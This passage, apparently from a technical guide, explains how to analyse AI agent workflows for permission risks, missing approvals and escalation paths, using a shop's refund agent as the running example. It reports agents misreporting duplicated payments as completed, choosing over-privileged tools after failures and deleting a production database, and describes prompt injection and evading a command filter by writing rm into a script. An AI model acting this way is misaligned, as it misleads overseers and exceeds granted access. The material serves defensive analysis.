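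*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) partly supports both sides. A brief hint about what was wrong with the tools raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, so the models could have recovered from most of these failures if they had recognized the problem. Scaffolding can sometimes supply that hint, since the code around a tool may be able to detect whether a failure is temporary.

The objection is convincing when the error message is accurate and another attempt is harmless, as with a mistyped order number or a failed courier lookup. A model will often handle these better than a fixed rule would, though it may also use a more powerful tool. The objection is much weaker for payments, because the model lacks the information it needs when it must decide. The shop also can't count on the agent to report the mistake afterwards. In 90% of the runs where Li's agents duplicated an action, they reported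 the task as completed, which may be one reason incident records so rarely name error recovery as a cause.

An analyzer could therefore warn only about tools that change something outside the agent and aren't safe to repeat. MCP lets a tool's developer declare that repeating a call is harmless, but the declaration is advisory and could be wrong. The shop can respond to a warning by adding a key only if the provider supports keys. In Li's sandbox, only two of the eleven actions that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services are worse. If the provider offers neither a key nor a limit on how late a payment can go through, the safest repair is to send every payment timeout to an employee, who can ask the provider before anyone pays again.

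## What an agent's tools and credentials allow it to do

The refund agent's email tool can do harm even when it works exactly as the developer wrote it, because it will send any customer's file to any address. Checks for dead ends, endless loops and unhandled errors miss this problem. Finding it requires a permission graph, which maps the tools and credentials each agent holds and the data and systems they give it access to. An analyzer uses the graph to determine what an agent could do, however unlikely the agent is to do it.

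Likelihood is a poor guide here because strangers can influence the agent. Anyone can email the shop, and a model may follow instructions in an email as if the shop had written them. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. A permission graph is based on the same principle, with the assumption that the model may request anything its tools allow.

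### The refund agent's permission graph

Written as a table, with invented credentials, the graph looks like this:

| Tool or input | Credential | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Mailbox login | Text that anybody can write |
| `get_order` | Order database login | Every customer's orders, names and addresses |
| `get_delivery` | Courier's API key | Delivery records for all the shop's parcels |
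| `issue_refund` | Payment provider's API key | Payments of any amount |
| `send_email` | Mail account and file store login | Any email address and any customer's file |

The agent can leak customer data because it can read strangers' mail, look up orders and send email. A stranger can quote somebody else's order number, ask for the full record and receive that customer's name and address. None of the three permissions would allow this alone, since the agent needs the lookup to get private data and email to pass it on to the stranger who wrote in. The fixed order of steps doesn't prevent the leak, because every refund request already goes from the mailbox through the lookup to the email step.

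*Inside the lethal trifecta*, a blog post by the security company Sophos, is named after this combination of private data, outside content and the ability to act. Sophos says the best-known attacks of this kind are still demonstrations by researchers, but a Google study in April 2026 found prompt injections on public web pages.

### Finding out what a tool reaches

An analyzer can't fill in such a table from the tools' names and descriptions. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also sends the size of the content to a metrics service. Their static analysis follows each input through the code and produces a "synopsis", which lists the effects the input can lead to. For this tool, the synopsis shows that the content can lead to both a file write and a network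 transmission, but it doesn't show that only the content's size is transmitted.

A more serious difficulty is that the model supplies the file path when the tool runs. A developer may want to allow writes in the project folder and forbid them elsewhere. The analysis has to consider every possible path, so it would reject the tool even if the agent only ever wrote inside the folder. Adam and colleagues therefore put a small sandbox around each file or network operation, which checks the actual path or address at run time. The static analysis then verifies that no operation bypasses its sandbox. They compared four setups on three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version:

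| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Legitimate versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Synopses alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Synopses and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is a small test on scenarios the researchers designed. It also assumes that something supplies the right rules for every request, which is a hard problem in itself.

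*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for a narrower set of more obvious dangers in Python agents. The scanner treats a tool's arguments as untrusted, because the model fills them in, and traces them to dangerous operations such as a database query or `eval()`, which runs text as code. It also searches for exposed passwords and keys, and checks the configuration files that connect agents to MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol) for risky settings such as write access to the whole disk.

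On a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and gave six false alarms, for a precision of 87%. Two general-purpose scanners gave no false alarms, but Semgrep found 10 of the vulnerabilities and Bandit found 11. Much of the difference comes from Semgrep finding one of the 12 credential vulnerabilities and none of the 10 in MCP configuration. The score probably overstates how well Agent Audit works, because Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark.

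The scanner's scoring could hide dangerous code. The scanner gives a finding inside a tool a starting confidence of 0.90, multiplies this by 0.2 if the code contains a recognized safety measure, and hides findings below 0.30. One recognized measure is `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type. If a tool checked that its argument was text and then ran it as code, the finding would score 0.18, and the developer would see no warning unless another rule caught it.

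Agent Audit would probably not flag the refund agent's email tool, because sending mail isn't among the dangerous operations that Zhang and colleagues list, and the scanner doesn't follow data from one function to another. The tool is dangerous because of what it can reach and which other tools the agent has, even though its code contains no unsafe operation.

### Which combinations of tools matter

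A single-loop agent with 12 tools can make 12² = 144 ordered pairs of calls, counting a tool followed by itself, and 12³ = 1,728 sequences of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, so an analyzer needs rules for which ones to report.

One rule is to label each tool by its role. If three of the 12 tools read outside content, four others read private data and another two send data out, only 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 three-tool combinations contain one of each. A developer could review those in an afternoon.

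Another rule is to keep only pairs where one tool's output can serve as the next tool's input. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first compares data types to rule out pairs that could never exchange data. A language model then reads the descriptions of the remaining pairs and discards those that make no sense. The method was tested on four agents with between 43 and 67 tools each. Of the 13,915 possible pairs within these agents, human annotators judged that data could usefully pass between the tools in only 720, or about 5%. AgentRaft found 653 of the 720 and wrongly included 42 others, so its recall was 91% and its precision 94%.

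Lin and colleagues use the resulting graph to find data over-exposure, where an agent passes on more than the task requires. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The tool that reads the record returns all of it, and the agent forwards the card number and security code as well. In symbols, slightly simplified, the over-exposed data are

D_OE = D_trans \ (D_int ∪ D_nec),

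meaning everything the agent transmitted except what the user intended to share and what the task needed.

The graph can't determine D_int or D_nec, because both depend on the user's request. AgentRaft therefore turns each path in the graph into test prompts, runs the agent and has three language models vote on which data were necessary. It reported over-exposure on 319 of 474 paths, and the researchers confirmed 295 of these by hand. With 150 prompts based on the graph, AgentRaft covered 99% of the known affected paths, while 300 prompts written without the graph covered less than 20%.

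The researchers also tested five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and found over-exposure in 759 of 2,337 runs (32%). All five ran on the same model, so the rate could be quite different with another model.

Some harmful pairs of tools don't pass data to each other directly. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with a tool that runs commands and a tool that writes files. The command tool refuses dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. But an attacker can write `rm` into a script with the file tool and then ask the command tool to run the script, so `rm` never appears in the command itself. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about safeguards on individual tools in general. Neither tool in the MCP server calls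 the other, so an ordinary analysis of the code finds no connection. A rule about matching inputs and outputs could easily miss the pair too, because the script passes through the file system.

Zha and colleagues' analyzer, SCAN-MCP, also connects two tools if one can create something the other relies on. A language model proposes the connections, and fixed rules discard those that don't fit the code. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 public MCP servers with about nine tools each, and 8,422 of the reports involved a chain of tools. The researchers tested a sample in a sandbox and reproduced 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. When they ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain, the harmful effect never occurred, so these faults depend on the combination of tools.

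SCAN-MCP combines only tools from the same server. If the shop's agent got its mail from one server and its customer records from another, SCAN-MCP would not combine the mail and records tools.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Splitting the work between two agents may not fix the shop's problem. A mail agent could read the emails and write tickets, while a service agent reads the tickets, looks up orders and sends replies. Neither agent would have all three permissions, but the mail agent could copy an attacker's instructions into a ticket, and the service agent might follow them.

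Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to check for this. It uses an influence graph with agents as nodes. An edge from agent U to agent V requires a way for them to meet, which means that U can write something that V reads, or that the two can exchange messages. It also requires that the influence is large enough to matter, measured by the distance between what the two agents can reach:

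d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here a and b are permissions on two resources, and D is the depth of the smallest part of the organization that contains both. The company has depth 0, its divisions have depth 1, and so on. F is a number from 1 to 2 that depends on how sensitive the resources are. In Parisel's example, one agent can write wire transfers in Finance and another can read release files in Engineering. The smallest unit containing both is the Operations division, so D = 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22, which just reaches the example's threshold. For two equally sensitive resources within one section of Finance, D = 3 and the distance is about 0.014.

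An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach along the edges. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two permissions farther apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly approved every edge.
- No agents can combine forbidden powers, for instance when one can influence another's decision to grant it access.

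If the graph has an edge from the shop's mail agent to its service agent, the mail agent's effective autonomy includes reading orders and sending email, and the split no longer hides the combination. But the edge may be missing, because the tickets and the customer records could easily belong to the same customer service team at depth 2. The distance between them would then be at most 2/32, or about 0.06, which is far below the example's threshold. The shop would have to choose a lower threshold, and the theory leaves that choice to the shop's judgment.

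The distance also doesn't depend on what an agent does with a resource. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero, so an agent with both permissions meets the first condition. Parisel presents the method as a worst-case screen for configurations that deserve review, and demonstrates it only on an invented company.

### Permissions that exceed the task

A permission can be necessary for one request and excessive for another. The refund agent needs a customer's address to answer a question about a missing parcel, but not to explain the return policy. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. The stated purpose of one skill in the study is to track and chart a user's working sessions, but the skill also instructs the agent to collect network settings and command history,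 and to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram.

SkillScope counts an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it, or if the agent can complete the task without it. It first builds a graph of everything a skill's instructions and scripts can do, and a language model marks the actions that don't clearly fit the skill's purpose. It then generates requests that trigger each marked action and runs the skill with and without that action. If the task still succeeds without it, the action was unnecessary. This standard is strict enough that a step that saves a backup copy could count as excessive.

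The first stage, reading the skills without running them, found at least one suspicious action in 8,328 of 68,312 public skills and discarded the other 88%. Test runs then confirmed faults in 6,590 skills, or about one in ten of the original set. They did not confirm a fault in about a fifth of the suspicious skills.

### Whether agents use the extra permissions

An excessive permission does no harm until the agent uses it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. The narrow tools do this through the normal personnel system, while the broad ones take more sweeping actions, such as writing directly to the database or updating every company directory at once.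 The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error.

Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of the scenarios before they had tried all the narrow ones. The highest rate was 65%, for a small model, Qwen3-8B. Even strong models used broad tools much more often after narrow ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It made one model much safer on a standard test, but raised its use of broad tools from 50% to 61%.

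Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also counted something that the original measure leaves out. Each narrow tool would have worked on a second attempt, so an agent that tried all three once and then used a broad tool still had no need to. These are the results for the five larger models:

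| Model | Broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Broad tool at any time | At any time, with labels | At any time, with labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 87% | 77% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 77% | 73% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 19% | 63% | 71% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 3% |

The labels cut the original measure by up to 19 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of broad tools. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry before switching worked better. Labels about response times didn't help, so the improvement came from the privilege information in the labels.

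Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low figures, but without labels or the instruction it also completed only 20% of the tasks, because it typically tried each narrow tool once, got three errors and stopped. Parkinson and colleagues also tested two smaller models without any tool failures. These models used a broad tool in only 8% and 6% of scenarios, compared with 70% and 88% when the narrow tools failed at first. A missing retry in a tool's code can therefore lead an agent to use a permission it would otherwise have left unused.

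The percentages show that developers can't rely on a model to avoid using permissions it doesn't need. They don't measure how often deployed agents use such permissions, because all of these models have newer successors and the simulated tasks always offered a broad alternative. An analyzer can flag when an agent has two tools for the same job and one gives broader access, and the developer can then remove that tool so that no model can choose it.

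### Where the graph stops being informative

Most coding agents have a shell tool, which lets the model run any command on a computer. In the permission graph, it is one node connected to everything the agent's user account can reach, including files, the network and other programs. Labeling tools by role no longer rules anything out, because the shell can play every role. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't analyze what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. In one of their scenarios, once the agent had seen a secret key, the version that used only synopses had to block every later shell command.

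For such an agent, an analyzer can learn more from the limits around the shell than from the list of tools. It can check which folders the account may write to, whether the sandbox has network access, and which credentials are stored inside it. These checks only establish the outer limit of what the agent can do. If the sandbox contains the project's code and allows connections to GitHub, the agent could publish the code there, and the graph doesn't distinguish that from a normal update.

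The graph also contains only the credentials the developer gave the agent. An agent that can read files may find others, as a coding agent did before it deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. A scanner like Agent Audit can search the project for stray keys before deployment, and each one it finds belongs in the graph. But it can't find a key that arrives later in an email or a tool's result. It also missed two vulnerabilities in its own benchmark, one of which was a credential in a text document.

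An agent may also use a permission it needs on the wrong target. The refund agent must be able to issue refunds, and the same code will refund the right order or the wrong one, depending on the order number the model supplies at run time.

Developers can shrink this problem by letting the code choose the target. The shop could replace its email tool with one that takes only the text of the message from the model:

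```python
def send_reply(state):
    mail.send(to=state["sender"], body=state["draft"])
```

An analyzer can trace the recipient to the field `sender` and check that no model output is ever written to that field. The repair is incomplete, because an attacker who writes in and quotes another customer's order number would still receive that customer's details. The lookup must therefore return only orders placed from the sender's address. An attacker who forges a customer's address gains nothing, since the reply goes to the real customer.

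### Whether restricted agents are still useful

The usual objection to restricting an agent's permissions is that people want agents because they can read private data, understand outside content and act on both. Sophos calls the resulting danger "the architectural cost of usefulness" and reports that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents so much that the agents became ineffective.

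For agents with a fixed job, the evidence is mostly against the objection. Wu and colleagues rewrote skills so that an excessive action ran only if the user's request called for it. This removed 89% of the excessive actions in their tests, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. The refund agent can still do its job if it can look up only the sender's orders and reply only to the sender. It still has all three parts of the dangerous combination, but a stranger can no longer use them to get another customer's data.

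The objection is much stronger for general-purpose assistants. Least privilege means giving an agent only what its task requires, and the developer of such an assistant doesn't know the task in advance. A user may ask it to summarize a contract and later to email the contract to a lawyer. The second request requires an email tool, but a prompt injection in the contract could make the assistant use that tool to send the contract to somebody else. Static analysis can reveal this path, but closing it without losing the feature requires a decision at run time, either by code that grants permissions for each request or by a person who approves the email before it goes out.

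## Missing approval and escalation paths

The refund agent can pay out $4,000 without asking anyone. It should need approval, meaning a person must agree before it pays. It also needs a way to escalate cases it can't settle by handing them to a person, but its `decide` step can only refund, refuse or look again.

An analyzer has to check for approvals and escalation paths differently. If a payment needs approval, for example, every path to the payment must go through the approval step, since a single path around it would let the agent pay without approval. For escalation, each step needs only one path to a person, which the agent takes when it gets stuck.

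### A checkpoint somewhere, or on every path

Agentproof's basic check passes if the workflow graph contains a human checkpoint anywhere. An optional, stronger check takes a list of sensitive tools and requires every path from the entry to any of them to pass through a human checkpoint. Xavier and colleagues implement this check by deleting the human checkpoints from the graph and searching forward from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, at least one path to that tool has no human checkpoint.

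Suppose the shop marks `issue_refund` as sensitive. These are the results for four versions of the agent:

| Version | Is there a human checkpoint? | Does the search still reach `issue_refund`? |
|---|---|---|
| The original agent | No (warning) | Yes (warning) |
| An employee reviews exchange offers | Yes | Yes (warning) |
| An employee approves every refund | Yes | No |
| An employee approves refunds above $500 | Yes | Yes (warning) |

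In the original agent, the search reaches the payment through `start` → `classify` → `get_order` → `decide` → `issue_refund`. Adding a review of exchange offers satisfies the basic check, but the same path remains because nobody reviews the refunds. If an employee approves every refund, deleting the approval step leaves `decide` connected only to the lookups and the email step, so the search can't reach the payment.

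The shop could remove the false alarm about the $500 rule by splitting the refund tool in two. The tool for small refunds would reject any amount above $500 in its own code, and only the tool for large refunds would be on the sensitive list. Small refunds would also need a limit on the total per order, or the agent could pay out $4,000 in eight refunds of $500.

An agent can pass the path check and still send a payment that the person refused. This happens if a single unconditional edge leads from the checkpoint to the payment. An analyzer should also read the router behind the checkpoint and make sure that no step changes the amount between the approval and the payment.

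Agentproof recognizes LangGraph's human steps by the word "human" in their names, so its check can both raise false alarms and overlook missing approvals. When the analyzer deletes the human steps, an approval step called `manager_signoff` stays in the graph and causes a false alarm. The analyzer would also delete a model step called `humanize_reply`, which makes emails sound friendlier, and treat every email that passes through it as approved. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for pausing a run instead.

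### Rules about the order of events

The path check can't tell whether one approval covers several payments. If the agent could go straight from one refund to another, the check would still pass, because every path to the first refund includes an approval. To catch this, an analyzer needs rules about the order of events. Agentproof has a small language for them:

| Form | Example | What breaks the rule |
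|---|---|---|
| `G !a` | `G !tool:drop_table` | `a` happens. |
| `a -> F b` | `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` | `a` happens again before `b`. |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | `tool:fetch_pii -> F[<=3] tool:anonymize` | `b` doesn't follow within `k` steps. |
| `a -> F b -> F c` | `tool:draft -> F tool:review -> F tool:send` | `a` happens again before `b` and `c` have followed in that order. |
| `a U b` | `action:read U decision:approve` | A step other than `a` happens before `b`. |

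(The example for `U` is invented. The language can also join two rules with `AND` or `OR`.)

Agentproof turns each rule into a finite automaton, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. In the rule `issue_refund -> F approve`, `approve` stands for the human checkpoint. The rule's automaton starts in the state *idle*. A refund moves it to *waiting*, and an approval moves it back to *idle*. A second refund before an approval moves it to *violated*, where it stays.

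The analyzer then searches through pairs, each made up of a step in the graph and a state of the automaton. It starts at the entry in *idle*, follows every edge and updates the state at each step. Ten steps and three states give at most 30 pairs, so the search is quick. If it reaches a pair that contains *violated*, some path through the graph breaks the rule. Here are the important pairs for three faulty designs, with the state after each step:

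| Design | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval comes after payment | (`decide`, idle) → (`issue_refund`, waiting) → (`approve`, idle) → (`send_email`, idle) | Passes |
| No approval | (`decide`, idle) → (`issue_refund`, waiting) → (`send_email`, waiting) | Passes |
| No approval, and the agent may pay again | (`decide`, idle) → (`issue_refund`, waiting) → (`decide`, waiting) → (`issue_refund`, violated) | Fails |

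The rule accepts a design that asks for approval after paying the refund and another that never asks, even though it appears to require approval. A design violates it only by issuing a second refund before an approval. Xavier and colleagues use the same form in their rule for software releases, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which they base on the change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard. Their rule therefore accepts an approval that comes after the release, when it is too late to prevent it.

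Their program may be stricter than their definition. It reported the drafted email that was never followed by a review, although under the definition this breaks the rule only if the agent drafts a second email. Perhaps the program also reports a violation when a run ends in *waiting*. That would catch the design with no approval step, but still not the design that requests approval too late.

Requiring prior approval takes a rule of the form "no refund until approval", written in logic as ¬refund U approve. Agentproof's language has `U` but accepts only plain events on either side of it, so a developer can't write the "not". It also has no operators for past events. A developer could instead tag every step except the refund as `harmless` and write `harmless U approve`. This would work when Agentproof monitors a run, but the static check, as the paper describes it, uses only a step's tools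 or its kind, so it couldn't use the tag.

The missing automaton would be just as small. It would start in *unapproved*, where any refund is a violation. An approval would move it to *approved*, and a refund would move it back, so each refund would need its own approval. All three designs in the table would fail at the first payment.

Until the language supports this, a developer can get the same result by combining two existing checks. The path check requires an approval before the first refund. The rule `issue_refund -> F approve`, which is nearly useless on its own, requires another approval between any two refunds.

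### Misplaced checkpoints

APSIS has rules about where human checkpoints belong. One warns when two checkpoints follow each other with no router between them. Suppose the shop wants its finance manager to approve refunds above $2,000 after an employee has approved them. Without a router, the manager would get every refund, including the $40 ones and those the employee had refused. Another rule covers checkpoints that a run can reach before any agent has done work, when the person would have nothing to approve.

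Both rules can give the wrong result. Some companies require two signatures on every payment, and a workflow may sensibly begin by asking a person for missing information. None of the rules Chen and colleagues published requires approval before a dangerous action, so APSIS would probably accept the refund agent's $4,000 payment.

One of the 36 new bugs that APSIS found was a skipped review. In a project called OpenAIWorkshop, the workflow returned the final revision of a text without sending it to the reviewer. The project's maintainers have since fixed the bug. A developer can easily cause this kind of bug by limiting the number of rounds in a review-and-revise loop, if the loop stops just after a revision. The path check would miss the bug if an earlier draft had gone through the reviewer, so a rule that catches it has to cancel the approval whenever the text changes.

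### Requests that nobody answers

APSIS treats a human checkpoint as a valid ending, so a workflow passes even if nobody answers the request. Agentproof's stricter check would also miss this, because it requires a path out of the checkpoint but not that the workflow ever follows it. In LangGraph, a customer whose refund needs approval could wait indefinitely.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard way for agents to work with people. It lets an agent attach a time limit to a question, along with a default for when nobody answers. An analyzer could check that every point where an agent must ask a person has both, and check what the default leads to. If an agent asks whether to issue a refund, for example, passing the request to a second employee would be a reasonable default, but "approve" would let the refund through without anyone's consent.

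The code doesn't show whether enough people are available to answer the agents' questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agents together ask questions faster, on average, than the person can answer them, the queue keeps growing, however well each workflow is designed. In the model, an agent with more work it can do alone may ask for help sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits.

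### What the person sees

Even when someone answers an approval request, they may not have the information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the request doesn't show the earlier step that put the raw rows in the file.

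The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
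| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display. The combined statement's improvement over the log could be due to chance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is closer to the displays at the top of the table than to those at the bottom. A raw command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

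An analyzer can detect part of this problem because the code determines what the approval request contains. If the shop's request shows an employee the order number and amount but not the delivery record, the employee can't tell whether the parcel arrived. An analyzer could compare the fields that `decide` reads with those in the request and list any that the request leaves out.

### Approval by habit

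People also approve requests without reading them carefully, especially after many harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

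An automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful. Users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, but most commands are safe, so this is weak evidence that they are careless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is better evidence of care, although they may reject plans for many reasons besides safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

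Many software practitioners also admit to approving agents' permission requests without reading them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain more privileges, which suggests reserving permission prompts for those actions.

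Asking for approval less often may not be enough to prevent overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group decided on every action as it came up. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

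The groups weren't fully comparable, because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with standing rules. Some approvals also may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who saw the request to call the airport approved it, and a traveler might welcome that call even without having asked for it.

Users sometimes save their habitual approval as a setting, which an analyzer can read. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists automatic approval as a factor in 80 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. An analyzer that finds a checkpoint in the code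 should also check the settings for a rule that bypasses it.

### Approvals that aren't needed

If people become less careful with each additional approval prompt, a false alarm about a missing approval can do harm. A developer who responds by adding an unnecessary checkpoint makes people less careful at the useful ones.

Agentproof's basic check would cause many such alarms if every developer switched it on. It flagged 10 of the 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote. They report a precision of 75% with one false alarm, which implies they counted three warnings as correct and excluded the other six as arguable. A brainstorming agent with no tools doesn't need anyone's approval, but the graph doesn't show how much harm an action would do if it went wrong.

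The developer has to supply that judgment, for example by listing the sensitive tools for the path check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the worst actions and allow the harmless ones, so a person reviews only the rest. Running commands in a sandbox can further reduce the number of actions that need approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reports that doing so cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

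### Whether the agent asks for help

To check for escalation paths, an analyzer can search backward from the step that hands a case to an employee. Any step the search doesn't reach has no path to that handoff. The refund agent needs such a path from `decide` and from a payment whose result is unknown. The approval step doesn't count as escalation, because the agent reaches it only after deciding to pay.

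The agent also has to take the route. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats this as a choice between the cost of an error, c_w, and the cost of a person's time, c_ℓ. If the agent would be wrong with probability p and the person would get it right, the agent should escalate when

p × c_w > c_ℓ.

Suppose an employee's time costs the shop $3 per case and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. The agent should then escalate a $40 refund if its chance of being wrong is above 7.5%, and a $4,000 refund if that chance is above 0.075%. Probably no model can estimate its own errors that precisely, and the paper found that some models overestimate their accuracy and act when they should escalate. For large refunds, a fixed approval rule is safer than letting the model decide.

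In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models completed 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. All of them had a way to ask, so an analyzer looking for a missing escalation path would have found nothing wrong with these agents. Training on when to ask improved one smaller model.

Agents with a narrower job can do much better. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes their cases. Its precision and recall for handing cases to a person are both above 90%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the coding agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it, but that doesn't show whether it asks at the right moments.

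Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied what happens after a handover. In August 2024, Alibaba let an agent answer standard customer questions on its shopping site Taobao, with employees supervising it. The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from the start:

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back with the same issue |
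|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software detected an issue beyond the agent's ability | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
| An employee stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

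Handing technical problems over to employees worked well, apart from the extra time it took. With frustrated customers, the handover came late in the chat, and employees then wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Part of this difference probably isn't due to the agent, because chats with frustrated customers tend to go badly under human staff too. Still, Wang and colleagues found that employees put in more effort when they took over early.

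All of Alibaba's chats had an escalation route, so a graph check would have passed them all. But the code partly determines when escalation happens. If a developer makes the agent hand over after two failed answers, an analyzer can find that limit and confirm that it leads to a person. The developer still needs records of real chats to choose between a limit of two and a limit of five.

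## How accurate the analyzers are, and who uses them

The checks described so far are useful only if most of their warnings are right and developers run them. The best evidence on accuracy comes from tests of APSIS, but there is much less evidence on who runs such tools.

### How the researchers tested APSIS

Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 orchestration frameworks. They excluded 78 that concerned matters such as configuration or model quality, which left 783 workflow bugs. About a quarter of these were structural defects, though the share ranged from 16% in Microsoft's Agent Framework to 49% in Haystack.

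They then built a benchmark of 135 buggy workflows, each paired with its repaired version. They included a bug only if it came from the workflow's wiring, showed up in the graph, could be reproduced by a minimal program, and had a fix that the maintainers had accepted. It also had to come from one of the six frameworks that APSIS can read.

APSIS's recall of 84%, false-positive rate of 8% and precision of 91% come from this benchmark. The analysis took a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow, which is fast enough to run after every change to the code. Chen and colleagues report rates for each kind of fault, and these are enough to work out the counts:

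| Kind of fault | Buggy workflows | Found from the graph's shape alone | Found with all rules | False alarms on repaired versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls and endless loops | 37 | 9 | 30 | 2 |
| Shared data | 32 | 10 | 26 | 2 |
| Routing | 25 | 16 | 22 | 5 |
| Data passed between steps | 19 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
| Sub-workflows with missing inputs | 13 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Roles and human checkpoints | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
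| Total | 135 | 67 | 113 | 11 |

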